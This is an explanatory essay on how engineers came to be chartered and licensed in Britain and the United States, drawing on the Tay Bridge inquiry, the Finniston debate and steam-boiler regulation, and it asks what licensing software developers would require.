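# How Engineers Came to Be Chartered and Licensed, and Whether Software Could Get There Faster

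## What licences, charters and accreditation are, and how to measure a profession's pace

Engineering is a regulated profession in much of the world. A civil engineer in Canada or the United States needs a licence to sign the design of a public bridge. In Britain, she can earn the title Chartered Engineer from a body with a royal charter. In all three countries, outside inspectors review engineering degree courses. Engineers and legislators took decades, and in some cases more than a century, to build these arrangements. Software developers have called their work engineering since about 1968 but have few such arrangements. What would they have to build to catch up, and how long did it take elsewhere?

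### One bridge, six terms

A **licence** is permission from the state without which a person may not do certain work or use a certain title. For example, the computer scientist David Parnas explains in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* that design documents for bridges and other structures in Canada must bear the seal of a Professional Engineer. A Professional Engineer (P.Eng. in Canada, PE in the United States) is an engineer whom a province or state has licensed.

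A **protected title** is a job title that only registered people may legally use, such as "Professional Engineer". **Reserved work** is work that a licensed person must, by law, do or sign, such as the bridge design. A legislature can create either without the other. Parnas notes that for much of what Canadian engineers do, an employer or customer may hire someone without a licence, though that person may not use the title.

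If the same bridge were built in Britain, its designer would probably be a Chartered Engineer. A **charter** is a Crown grant that lets a body award such titles without barring anyone else from the work. The law mostly leaves it to the client to decide whether to insist on a chartered designer. In *The development of self-regulation in four UK professional communities*, Lester (2016) found that the four groups he studied had come to regulate themselves without a statute, with one partial exception.

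The engineer may also hold a **certification** in, say, bridge inspection, which is a recognised body's statement that she is competent. Certification is usually voluntary, and she does not need it to seal a drawing. **Accreditation** is the approval of her university course as adequate preparation for the profession.

### The three institutions that Parnas wants for software

Parnas has argued for at least twenty years that the state should license software developers. The most complete short account of what that would take is Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, which identifies three institutions in the traditional professions and gives a reason why each arose.

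- A *licensing authority* identifies competent practitioners and disciplines the ones who practise badly. Engineering acquired such authorities because people who needed an engineer often could not tell a qualified one from anybody else offering the service.
- *Demand-side legislation* is his name for laws that reserve work. Legislators passed them once they saw that an unqualified designer could endanger the public.
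- An *accreditation authority* reviews degree courses. Licensing authorities found it more efficient to judge a course than to judge the education of every applicant who had taken it.

The institutions depend on one another. An accreditor has to know what the licence requires, and a licence gives its holder little besides a title unless the law reserves some work for licence holders. That is why Parnas calls progress on licensing software developers "almost inconsequential" while no law reserves any of their work. He also thinks the licensers and accreditors cannot start properly, because nobody has agreed on what a software engineer must be able to do.

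The usual remedy is a **body of knowledge**, an agreed written account of what a practitioner must know, on which a board can base its examinations. Parnas expects every such attempt in software to fail because there are so many facts, developers disagree about which ones matter, many go stale within a few years, and many concern particular tools whose designers made arbitrary choices. He would rather list capabilities, and points to a list that Carl Landwehr and colleagues published in 2017. His criticism seems right, but his alternative seems incomplete, because a board would still have to turn "can apply abstract design principles" into an examination that some candidates fail.

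His history of why licensing arose is also simpler than the evidence suggests, at least for engineers. In *Specialization and Regulation*, Law and Kim (2004) estimated what led American states to adopt licensing laws sooner for eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930. If states passed these laws because buyers couldn't judge a stranger's competence, heavily urban states should have moved first, since a professional's local reputation counts for less in a city. Urban states did move sooner on physicians, attorneys, architects and veterinarians, but for engineers the urban share of the population made no statistically significant difference. States with more engineers per head were more likely to adopt a law. That looks like a profession lobbying for its own licence, although, as Law and Kim point out, honest practitioners who wanted to drive out quacks would have lobbied too.

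With those two factors held constant, engineers also got their laws later than barbers did. Law and Kim suggest this was because firms hired most engineers, so ordinary consumers had little cause to worry about them. *American Machinist*, a trade paper of the period, described the employer as usually something of an engineer himself. Parnas counts direct dealings with the public among the conditions that justify regulating a profession, and he believes software development now meets them all. But most developers work for firms, as most engineers did, and if Law and Kim are right, that alone would delay a licence, whatever its merits.

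### Wilensky's order of steps

Parnas describes an established profession. The classic account of how occupations reach that point is *The Professionalization of Everyone* (1964), in which the Berkeley sociologist Harold Wilensky studied the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence. People begin to do the work full time and claim it as theirs. Those who care about standards set up a training school, and if it starts outside the universities, it becomes part of them within two or three decades. Practitioners then organise, first locally and later nationally. Towards the end they win legal protection for their monopoly, and finally they adopt a formal code of ethics.

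American civil engineers fit this well. A history from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, treats civil engineering as a profession "by any practical yardstick" from about 1820, when the major canal and railway projects began. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute offered an engineering degree from 1835, according to ASEE Prism's *Becoming an Engineer* (2019), and the older colleges followed in the 1840s. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), founded in 1852, promised at the outset to vouch for engineers' credentials as the Institution of Civil Engineers did in Britain. But the first American licensing law for engineers came only in 1907, in Wyoming, according to the ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*.

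| Wilensky's step | American civil engineers |
|---|---|
| Full-time occupation | By about 1820 |
| Training, then university courses | Rensselaer degree from 1835; Union College 1845, Yale 1846, Brown and Harvard 1847 |
| National society | ASCE, 1852 |
| Legal protection | Wyoming, 1907 |
| Formal code of ethics | ASCE, 1914 |

The whole run took more than ninety years. From the national society to the first licensing law took fifty-five.

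The order is only a tendency, and it varies between professions and countries. American colonies and early states loosely regulated medicine long before doctors founded the American Medical Association in 1847, so the law came before the national society. The sociologist Julia Evetts, in *Similarities in Contexts and Theorizing*, contrasts the guild-like professions of Britain and America, which grew up around practitioners' associations and the market, with a continental pattern of "professionalization from above". In that pattern, the state's training and examinations for civil servants became the model for other academic occupations. A country that follows it may have state examinations before it has an independent professional society. Wilensky knew that his sequence had exceptions and attributed them to power struggles.

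The sequence is also unreliable as a recipe, because Wilensky drew it from occupations that had already become established professions. It cannot show that another occupation will become one by taking the same steps. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* in 1980, Wilensky said his main theme was that very few occupations would gain the authority of the established professions, and he recalled his astonishment at how many association leaders had asked him to solve their problem. Stan Lester similarly warns British professional bodies that medicine and law are atypical and make poor models.

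In the same commentary, Wilensky highlighted the idea that he considered most original and that readers had mostly overlooked. An occupation has the best basis for claiming exclusive control of a kind of work when its knowledge is neither too general nor too narrow. Laymen think they already have knowledge that is too general, and knowledge that is too narrow can be reduced to a routine. A mixture of book learning and tacit skill acquired under supervision persuades the public. Together with Parnas's complaint that much software knowledge is specific to particular tools, this suggests that software has a more basic problem than a lack of committees.

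*A Mature Profession of Software Engineering* (1996), by Gary Ford and Norman Gibbs of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, divides a profession into eight components instead of using a sequence like Wilensky's. The components are initial professional education, accreditation, skills development, certification, licensing, continuing professional development, a code of ethics and a professional society. Ford and Gibbs grade each one by how far it has developed, so an occupation can be advanced in one and undeveloped in another. This describes software better than a single position in a sequence. The model's weakness for this report is that it treats licensing as one component, so a state that protects a title and a state that reserves work would score alike.

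### Six milestones

Six dates make it possible to compare engineers, boiler inspectors and programmers on one scale.

- **National society**: practitioners found a body for the whole country.
- **Accredited degree**: an outside body approves a course as preparation for the profession. This usually comes long after the first degree.
- **Code of ethics**: a body with members adopts written rules of conduct for them.
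- **Protected title**: a law restricts the job title to registered people.
- **Reserved work**: a law requires a licensed person to do or sign some defined task.
- **Liability rule**: a court or legislature settles who pays when the work fails. The rule may be *professional negligence* (also called malpractice), which makes practitioners liable for falling below the standard of competent members of their profession, or *strict liability*, which covers harm from a defective product whether or not anyone was careless.

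Wilensky's sequence and Ford and Gibbs's list both leave out liability. It belongs here because courts can impose it on an occupation that has none of the other five, and because it interacts with them. Law and Kim found that medical licensing in the American states led to more malpractice suits reaching the appeal courts. They attribute this to the licence defining the standard of practice more clearly, which made it easier for a patient to show that a doctor had not met it. The doctors who had campaigned for licensing strongly opposed the suits.

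A profession's pace can look quite different depending on whether one dates a milestone from its first adoption or from when most places had adopted it. The first American licensing laws for physicians and dentists came in the 1870s, but most states did not have them until the early 1900s. Accountants, architects and nurses generally got their first laws in the 1890s and early 1900s, and most states followed in the 1910s and 1920s.

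### When software's clock starts

Software engineering is usually dated to a conference that NATO's science committee sponsored at Garmisch, Germany, from 7 to 11 October 1968. Brian Randell, who edited the conference report with the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, described the event most recently in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* (Randell, 2018). Large organisations had come to depend on big programs, and too many of the largest projects were going badly. The participants found that they shared this worry, and some spoke of a "software crisis". They intended their report for governments and officials as well as for colleagues.

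NATO's study group on computer science chose the conference's title, "software engineering", to be provocative, Randell says, because it named "a requirement rather than a reality". A second conference, in Rome in 1969, went worse. Some participants talked as if the subject already existed, researchers and practitioners quarrelled, and the organisers turned out to be hoping that NATO would pay for an International Software Engineering Institute. Tom Simpson of IBM responded with a satire on "masterpiece engineering", in which a student named L. da Vinci is promoted to manager and has to procure the paints and brushes. The institute was never created. The conference left Randell so disillusioned that he refused for years to use the term "software engineering".

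The year 1968 marks the arrival of a name, and there are decent arguments for other dates. People wrote programs for a living well before Garmisch. Dating a discipline by its societies, which the National Academies history describes as perhaps the least ambiguous method, would put the start of computing in 1947, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was founded. But Parnas classes the ACM as a technical society, which spreads scientific knowledge, rather than a body that restrains practitioners in the public interest. On that view, software had no equivalent of a professional regulator in 1947 or 1968. A later date is also possible, since Randell thinks software became a commodity, with a recognisable industry, perhaps only when IBM began to price it separately from its machines in 1969.

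That industry then split, in Randell's account, between large bespoke systems, which a supplier builds once for one customer, and packages that thousands or millions of people buy and, in effect, test. The Garmisch participants were worried about bespoke systems, which resemble bridges because each has one design for one client, and somebody could put a seal on it before use. A package that keeps changing after release has no obvious point at which to seal it.

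How quickly software reached licensing depends on the starting date. Its first American licence came in 1998, when Texas opened its engineering licence to software engineers. That was thirty years after the Garmisch conference and fifty-one after the founding of the ACM, compared with the fifty-five years civil engineers waited between founding their society and Wyoming's law. Both software figures somewhat overstate the profession's pace, because Texas already had a licensing board and a statute and needed only to add a discipline, while Wyoming had to create both.

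## British civil and mechanical engineers: a charter without a licence

No law has ever required British civil engineers to hold a general licence. They founded their national society in 1818, thirty-four years before the Americans founded theirs, and had a royal charter within ten years. They began examining newcomers about seventy years after that, and first shared a title with other kinds of engineer in the 1960s.

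### Election by peers, then examinations

Britain already had a Society of Civil Engineers, which John Smeaton had founded in 1771, but it was an exclusive social body. The young engineers who started the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) struggled for two years to attract members, according to ASCE's *The Institution of Civil Engineers*. In 1820 they made Thomas Telford, the country's most famous builder of roads and canals, their president, and he used his political and social connections to bring in members from Britain and abroad. ICE's *Our history* describes the charter of 1828 as his most important achievement for the Institution. The charter made the ICE a legal corporation and gave it standing, but did not reserve any engineering work for its members.

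Engineers learned the trade by pupillage. A family paid an established engineer a premium, and the young man spent several years in his office and on his sites. There was no common syllabus, so what a pupil learned depended on his master and the jobs under way. Once he had a record of work, existing members could propose him for election, and the membership voted. Grace's Guide's *1874 Institution of Civil Engineers* lists twenty-six men elected as associates in one ballot, many with their post or employer. They included a surveyor to a local board near Birmingham, an assistant engineer on the Cape railways and the engineer-in-chief to the government of Bolivia.

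Election therefore showed that practising engineers knew a man's work and thought well of it. That meant something while the profession was small, but a client could learn little from it about what the man knew. Election also shut out beginners. Students could not join the ICE until 1867, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), and younger men formed their own societies. Pupils and draughtsmen at one London firm founded theirs in 1859.

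The ICE introduced entrance examinations in the 1890s and, according to Ancestry's *UK, Civil Engineer Records, 1820-1930*, had become both an educational and a qualifying body by the end of the century. It also began to rely on other institutions' examinations, a practice that resembled later accreditation. King's College London, according to its 1898–99 calendar, offered a preliminary certificate in engineering that students could take in their first year and that qualified them for admission as Students of the ICE.

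Mechanical engineers took these steps in a different order. They founded the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) in 1847 and began examining applicants in 1913, but received a royal charter only in 1930. IMechE's *1913 Associate Membership Examination* (1913) preserves the first papers, from that October. According to Professional Engineering's *Shakespeare, historical novels and aviation*, applicants for the junior grade sat four three-hour papers over two days, in English, mathematics, mechanics and either physics or chemistry. Applicants for associate membership sat five papers over six days, including two on technical subjects of their choice and one on general knowledge. Applicants with a matriculation or degree certificate from a British university could claim exemption.

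| | Civil engineers (ICE) | Mechanical engineers (IMechE) |
|---|---|---|
| National society | 1818 | 1847 |
| Royal charter | 1828 | 1930 |
| Entrance examinations | 1890s | 1913 |

The civil engineers had a royal charter for about seventy years without an examination. The mechanical engineers had an examination for seventeen years before they received a charter, which shows that a profession can test its members without one.

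The ICE's 1828 charter did not give members a distinctive title. Evening Post's *Institution of Civil Engineers* (1924), a letter from London printed in a New Zealand newspaper that March, reported that a supplemental charter now entitled them to call themselves "chartered civil engineers". The ICE's council explained that, because its use was unregulated, "civil engineer" no longer carried any weight as a qualification, and that the public did not really understand the letters members put after their names. The Institution had lost control of the job title and now protected only the form with "chartered" in front.

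### Why the Tay Bridge did not lead to a licence

The fall of the Tay Bridge was probably the disaster most likely to have given Britain licensed engineers. On 28 December 1879 a storm brought down the thirteen high girders of the railway bridge over the Tay estuary at Dundee, along with a train and everyone aboard it. A contemporary trade press report, reprinted in part in The Engineer's *January 1880 the aftermath of the Tay Bridge disaster*, called the fall a reproach to British engineering science. The Board of Trade, the ministry that oversaw railway safety, set up a court of inquiry within days, which delivered its findings on 30 June 1880, according to The Courier's *The Tay Rail Bridge Disaster report*.

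The court had three members: Henry Rothery, a lawyer and the Commissioner of Wrecks; William Yolland, the Chief Inspector of Railways; and William Barlow, the president of the ICE. They agreed that the cross-bracing between the iron columns, and its fastenings, had been too weak to resist the wind. Rothery blamed the designer, Sir Thomas Bouch, entirely for the design and mainly for the construction and maintenance. Yolland and Barlow thought blaming individuals was outside their remit and wrote a separate twelve-page report.

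That shorter report largely explains why no licence followed. In the passage reproduced in the Open University's *Conclusion of the BoT enquiry*, the two engineers wrote that the Board of Trade had no requirement about wind pressure on railway structures and that the profession had no understood rule about it either. They recommended that the Board establish rules. An examiner in 1870 could hardly have failed Bouch for ignoring a rule that did not exist. A licensing board would not have turned him away as a quack either, since he was a member of the ICE and had received a knighthood a few months before the collapse.

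Yolland had helped set the standard Bouch worked to. *Court of Inquiry Findings*, a page on the Tay Bridge Disaster history website, prints their letters of October 1869. Bouch asked whether he needed to allow for wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet, and Yolland replied that the Board did not take it into account. Bouch later lengthened the high spans to as much as 245 feet to save the cost of a pier. The advice no longer covered what he built, but the state's chief expert had treated wind as negligible for a very similar bridge. Licensing tests whether a person has the profession's existing knowledge, which was inadequate in this case.

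The inquiry ended Bouch's career before any licensing board could have struck him off. The promoters of a bridge over the Forth dropped his design, and he died four months after the court reported.

The authorities responded by regulating bridges. In 1881 a Board of Trade committee recommended that designers allow for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot. This was very cautious, since Benjamin Baker, an engineer who examined the wreck, told the inquiry that the wind that night could not have exceeded 15 pounds. For the new Forth crossing, which Baker designed, Parliament had the Board inspect every stage of construction and report quarterly until the bridge was finished, as the Open University's *Forth Bridge* recounts. When a committee of Parliament considered the replacement Tay Bridge, the Board obtained the power to appear before it with counsel and witnesses, according to a Commons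 exchange of April 1882 in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

Ministers would not go further and supervise every railway bridge. According to Hansard, Joseph Chamberlain, the President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons in December 1882 that this would need "an army of officials" and would increase the danger by weakening the railway companies' sense of responsibility. Inspection also had a poor recent record. In February 1881, also according to Hansard, an MP complained that Board of Trade officers had passed both the Tay Bridge and a similar bridge over the Solway, which had since failed too.

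Parliament eventually reserved one kind of civil engineering. After a dam above Dolgarrog in north Wales failed in 1925 and killed sixteen people, the Reservoirs (Safety Provisions) Act 1930 confined the design and inspection of large reservoirs to engineers on official panels, and later legislation still does. A large reservoir is easy to define in a statute and has an identifiable owner, so this law was much easier to write than one reserving "engineering" would have been.

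### One title for every branch

By the middle of the twentieth century Britain had many engineering institutions, each with its own examinations and standards for qualified membership. The main ones formed a joint council in 1962, which received a charter in 1965 as the Council of Engineering Institutions (CEI). Qualified members of its constituent bodies could now call themselves Chartered Engineers, or CEng. Existing members received the title based on their membership, without a new examination, a practice called *grandfathering*.

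The institutions shared a title before they adopted a common standard for awarding it. The CEI's examinations replaced those of the Institution of Electrical Engineers (IEE) in 1969, according to the IET, and from 1973 the CEI expected every new Chartered Engineer to have a degree. That was eight years after the shared title was introduced, which is quick by the standards of this history. The change was possible because the institutions already had members, examiners and a habit of judging applicants, and because engineers who did not want the title could ignore it without risking their jobs.

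### Finniston's authority and the council that replaced it

In July 1977 the Labour government set up an inquiry into the supply, training and regulation of engineers under Sir Monty Finniston, a metallurgist who had run British Steel. Ministers wanted to know why British manufacturing was losing ground and whether the way the country trained and treated its engineers was partly to blame. Public safety was a minor theme. According to The Welding Institute, Finniston's committee found that the state took part in registering engineers in every foreign country it studied, whereas in Britain private institutions did the job.

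The committee reported in January 1980 with eighty recommendations. The most contentious was to create a statutory engineering authority of fifteen to twenty people. The Secretary of State would choose its members, and Parliament would fund it at first. The authority would take over accreditation and registration and press companies to make better use of engineers.

The Commons debated the plan on 13 June 1980 (Hansard, 1980). The Department of Industry had consulted about 370 institutions, companies and other bodies. Most agreed with the diagnosis and wanted some new national body, but many objected to ministers choosing its members and suggested that the Privy Council do it instead. Arthur Palmer, a Labour MP, pointed out that the head of the Privy Council was a member of the government. The CEI, which stood to lose most, proposed three separate bodies instead of one. Les Huckfield, speaking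 for Labour, recalled that the civil, mechanical, mining and production engineers had opposed holding an inquiry at all.

The objectors thought that a body of ministerial appointees would amount to government interference in the profession's affairs. They also argued that the institutions had maintained standards and training for many years, and saw no reason why someone else should decide who was competent. Other respondents thought that building on the existing framework would be less disruptive and perhaps just as fruitful. Some of this was self-interest, since a state register would have removed a main reason for joining the institutions, but the point about disruption was fair.

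The engineers were divided. The IEE had campaigned for the inquiry and wanted the public to be able to identify the engineers on a project and find out how they had qualified. Huckfield endorsed the IEE's view that registration should lead to licensing. He thought self-regulation had failed and wanted the government to ensure that people working on large publicly funded projects were properly qualified, registered and "perhaps licensed".

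Some Conservatives agreed. Keith Hampson said that Parliament must disregard the institutions' powerful voice, and he suggested licensing consultants at least, mentioning the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works. He also doubted that Finniston's authority would have enough power, because Finniston was relying on persuading about a hundred leading companies and expecting others to follow. Gwilym Roberts, a Labour MP, said that certain mathematicians were ideal for some engineering jobs but might not be on the register, a difficulty that software would later make worse.

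The employers' position was mixed. Huckfield said the Confederation of British Industry and the Engineering Employers' Federation were among the bodies that attached great importance to the authority, but another speaker that day noted that the Federation preferred the word "council" (Hansard, 1980).

On 7 August 1980 Sir Keith Joseph, the Secretary of State for Industry, announced that there would be no statutory body. Hansard (1980) describes his alternative, a new body under royal charter with responsibilities similar to those Finniston had proposed. The government would nominate the first members for a limited period only, so the state would have no lasting say over who set the standards. The new body would set standards for degree courses and individuals, and the existing institutions would continue to judge engineers by carrying out the visits and assessments.

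They still had to agree on the charter. According to The Structural Engineer's *Institution Notes* (1981), the department unexpectedly circulated a revised draft in January 1981, then a second a week later. On 28 January the presidents of the sixteen chartered institutions and the chairman of the CEI sent Joseph a joint letter. The Engineering Council received its charter that November, twenty-two months after Finniston reported.

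The statutory authority would have given ministers control of the register, which a later government could have used as the basis for a licence. But as Finniston designed it, the authority would have relied mostly on persuasion, and unregistered engineers could have gone on working as before. The 1980 argument was mainly about who should control a voluntary register, and only a few MPs pressed for reserving work for registered engineers.

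### How registration works today

To become a Chartered Engineer, a candidate has to meet the Engineering Council's competence standard, UK-SPEC, which covers knowledge, practical problem-solving, leadership, communication and professional commitment, including following a code of conduct. Candidates usually have a master's-level degree from an accredited course, though those without one can offer other evidence of the same understanding. The candidate applies to an institution that covers her field, submits an account of her work, and is interviewed by assessors who are themselves registered engineers. Peers still judge candidates, as they did in the Victorian ballot, but they now have to apply a written standard.

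The Engineering Council licenses forty institutions to assess candidates rather than assessing them itself. In 2025 it carried out thirteen licence reviews and twenty-eight risk assessments of these institutions, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025*. (A "licence" here is the Council's permission to an institution, not a state licence to practise.) The institutions can remove an engineer from the register for misconduct or incompetence. She may then no longer call herself a Chartered Engineer, though anyone in Britain may use the title "engineer". In most fields she may also carry on designing things, subject to what clients will accept and the risk that a court finds her negligent.

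The register held 211,574 people at the end of 2025, of whom 78 per cent, or about 165,000, were Chartered Engineers. The rest were registered as incorporated engineers or technicians, titles with less demanding requirements. EngineeringUK's *The Engineering and Technology Workforce* (2026) gives a figure of 6.3 million people in British engineering and technology occupations, including 4.0 million in core occupations. Excluding the 42,087 registrants who live abroad, the register covers about 4 per cent of the core workforce and under 3 per cent of the wider one.

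The workforce figures behind those percentages include many people who would never seek a chartered title, which makes registration look less common among professional engineers than it is. But 37,313 registrants are seventy or older, and many of them must have retired, which pushes the percentages up. EngineeringUK also has doubts about the survey behind its estimate, although it trusts the overall totals. Even with these caveats, only a minority of engineers register.

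The register is also shrinking, and fell by about 3,100 people in 2025. The year before, 9,368 people joined for the first time but more left, according to the Engineering Council's *Annual Registration Statistics Summary 2024* (2025), and over a third of registrants were older than sixty.

In 2016 the three largest institutions, for the civil, mechanical and electrical engineers, commissioned a review from John Uff, a barrister who had trained as a civil engineer. Uff (2017), in *UK Engineering 2016*, estimated that up to three million "engineers" had no connection with any institution. He found little interest in the titles below Chartered Engineer and proposed replacing all three grades with two. He wrote that the profession had, "for better or worse", rejected the offer of a statutory basis, and advised it to make the most of the flexibility of self-regulation. By his account it had made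 little use of that flexibility, since its structure had repeatedly proved resistant to change.

Pressure for statutory control has returned since the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In its 2025 report, the Engineering Council lists among its high risks that reviews of the profession could end with another body taking over the Council's registers.

### Chartered software engineers

Software developers can already join this system. The British Computer Society, now BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is one of the Council's licensed institutions, and a developer can also apply through the IET. Trevor Burridge, a freelance consultant, described the route in a sidebar to John Speed's *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999), when it had been open for nearly a decade. An applicant needed an accredited degree, about two years of approved training and experience in a responsible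 post, though long experience could replace the training and sometimes the degree. Existing members had to sponsor her, and a panel of experts gave her a technical interview. If she succeeded, she received the same title as a chartered civil engineer, on similar terms.

So Britain had a chartered route for software engineers by about 1990, roughly eight years before Texas opened its licence to them. Burridge reported that only a small minority of developers held any kind of membership, let alone chartered membership. He gave no number, and the Council's summaries for 2024 and 2025 do not include one, since they sort registrants by title, age, sex and residence. Uff says that the three largest institutions represent 70 per cent of professional engineers. If their share of the register is similar, BCS and the three dozen other institutions have about 60,000 registrants among them, which is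 a rough ceiling for BCS. The Council's technician title for information and communications technology has relatively few holders.

Burridge thought the main reason was that employers did not ask for the title. Their advertisements listed skills such as C++ and Java, which he estimated had a half-life of three years. He also described a cycle in which employers left the title out of advertisements because few software engineers were chartered, and developers did not apply for it because advertisements did not mention it.

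The trap is real, but it probably explains less than Burridge supposed. Most British engineers in other fields do not register either, though they have had a common title since the 1960s. Employers who hire a developer can look at her code, set her a test or watch her work for a few months, and they learn more from this about how she will do on next year's project than they would from a judgement of her general competence. Law and Kim give a similar explanation for why American engineers got their licensing laws late, which is that the firms that hired them could look after themselves. A title helps more when people have to rely on a stranger's design without being able to check it, as those living below a dam do.

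Higher pay might have given developers a reason of their own to register. In 2025 the Engineering Council reported that registered engineers earn more than others (BINDT, the institute for non-destructive testing, *Survey reveals higher salaries for professionally registered engineers*). But people join the register at thirty-four on average, and those who do are likely to be ambitious and well established already, so the survey can't show that the title raised anyone's salary. It also covers engineers in general, whereas Burridge, writing about software, said that chartered status brought "no extra benefits or pay".

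## Steam boilers: inspecting the machine before licensing its designer

After the Tay Bridge fell, the British government made rules for bridges but did not license their designers. Governments and insurers had been treating steam boilers in much the same way for decades, testing and inspecting them. When legislators considered licensing anyone, it was usually the boiler's operator rather than the engineer who designed it.

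Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, used this history to warn programmers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992). She begins with James Watt, whose engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Watt campaigned against higher pressures because he expected more explosions. His patent expired in 1800, and Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. Engineers improved the engines quickly but understood little of what happened inside a boiler, and boilers began to burst.

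### The Franklin Institute and two steamboat laws

Steamboats were the first widespread use of high-pressure steam in America. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848, according to Leveson's paper, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). In 1817, a committee of Philadelphia's city council proposed pressure tests and a second, locked safety valve, but the state legislature ignored the proposal.

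In February 1830 the boiler of the *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, then agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. The experiments cost about $1,500, which Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes as the first federal money ever spent on private research.

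The Institute's investigators built a small glass boiler, so that they could watch the water, and a larger iron one. They then tested what steam engineers believed about explosions:

- Many engineers thought that water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. The investigators injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam and found that the pressure fell. The more water they added, the further it fell.
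- Another theory was that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. The experiments showed that it did not break down.
- Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. The investigators took boilers to a quarry outside the city, raised the pressure slowly, and burst them anyway.
- French law required a plug of soft alloy that would melt and release the steam if the boiler overheated. The Institute found that pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy and made the plug unreliable. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube.

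The Institute reported in 1836 and 1837, and recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Its findings spread slowly. Apart from instalments in the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies were printed, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Most rivermen had no easy access to the results until 1849, when the Patent Office included long extracts in a report and distributed 10,000 copies.

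Congress passed the Steamboat Act of 1838 after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April and killed about 150 people. The Act required an inspection every six months but did not tell inspectors what to look for. An inspector's only income from the work was the five dollars the owner paid for each visit. Many inspections were cursory and some were fraudulent. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise. This rule might have been powerful, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

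The second Act, in 1852, corrected most of these faults. It created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors no longer depended on the owners for their fees. Once a year an inspector gave each boiler a *hydrostatic test*, filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 psi. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits without the violence of a steam explosion. The Act also required makers to use iron plate stamped with its quality, and owners to fit safety valves, one of them in a locked case.

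Inspectors could also license pilots and the engineers who ran the engines. These were full licences, fifty-five years before any state licensed engineering as a profession. Steamboat owners had lobbied for them. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the owners wanted to shift some of the cost of training to the government and the engineers, or to stop competitors from hiring cheap, unqualified men. The owners also persuaded Congress to drop the presumption of negligence.

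### Did the 1852 Act work?

The historian John Burke gave the standard account in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). He argued that before 1852 Americans trusted the self-interest of businessmen to protect passengers, and that deaths on the rivers slowly destroyed that trust. Like Burke, Leveson credits the 1852 law with reducing steamboat accidents.

Langlois and fellow economists doubted that the system had been failing before the government stepped in. Because traffic on the western rivers grew enormously, they divided explosions and deaths by the total miles that passengers and crew travelled. The table averages their yearly rates per billion person-miles over several periods.

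| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1833–37 | 23 | 221 |
| 1839–43 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

Explosions per mile had fallen by about four-fifths before the 1852 Act. The rate halved from before the weak 1838 Act to after it, but Langlois and colleagues found no effect from that law once they allowed for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and crowding. They did find a large and statistically significant effect from the 1852 Act. They calculate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, compared with an actual 2.2. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to a projected 3.7 against an actual 2.2, which suggests that the law mostly brought forward an improvement that was already under way.

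Some of the drop probably had other causes. Around 1850 boatbuilders adopted glass water gauges, wrought-iron boiler ends and the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boiler when the boat stopped. Earlier pumps ran off the paddle shaft and stopped with the boat, which was when most explosions happened. These changes came so close to the Act that eight years of later data cannot cleanly separate their effects from the law's. The study was also a first draft. Still, the economists tested other dates for the law's effect, and 1852 fitted best.

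The new service introduced a safety device, the Evans patent safety guard, that many working engineers resented. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the episode as a failure of scientific technology in the service.

### Insurers who inspected what they insured

The 1852 Act covered boats. In factories, private bodies inspected boilers for the rest of the century, and Britain's experience shows how far voluntary inspection could go. British records list 209 deaths from land boilers in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, although better recording accounts for some of the rise.

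In 1855 William Fairbairn, a leading engineer, persuaded Manchester manufacturers to form an association for inspecting boilers. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, a member firm paid a £2 entrance fee and thirty shillings a year per boiler, and received a written report after each inspection. Firms did not have to follow the advice. Fairbairn said openly that the association was also meant to remove any excuse for government inspection.

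Boiler owners wanted insurance as well as advice. In 1859 a rival company began to both inspect and insure boilers. The Manchester association thought insurance would make owners careless, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it offered a guarantee that amounted to insurance. Insurance gave the inspecting company a weak financial reason to find faults. Owners often insured a boiler for about £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at risk the insurer sometimes didn't inspect it.

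By 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of Britain's boilers, under a fifth of the lowest estimate of the total. They could refuse to renew a policy but could not shut a boiler down. The chairman of one insurer told a parliamentary committee that owners had gone on using boilers his company had rejected, sometimes with disastrous results. Safety-conscious firms were the most likely to pay for inspection, so the good record of inspected boilers overstates what the inspectors achieved.

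The committee nevertheless rejected compulsory inspection. Its chairman sat on the committee of the Manchester association, and nine of its members represented Lancashire constituencies. From 1875 the trade unions asked for a certificate of competence for the men who tended boilers, but employers and insurers resisted. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade to investigate them, but it provided for neither inspection nor certificates.

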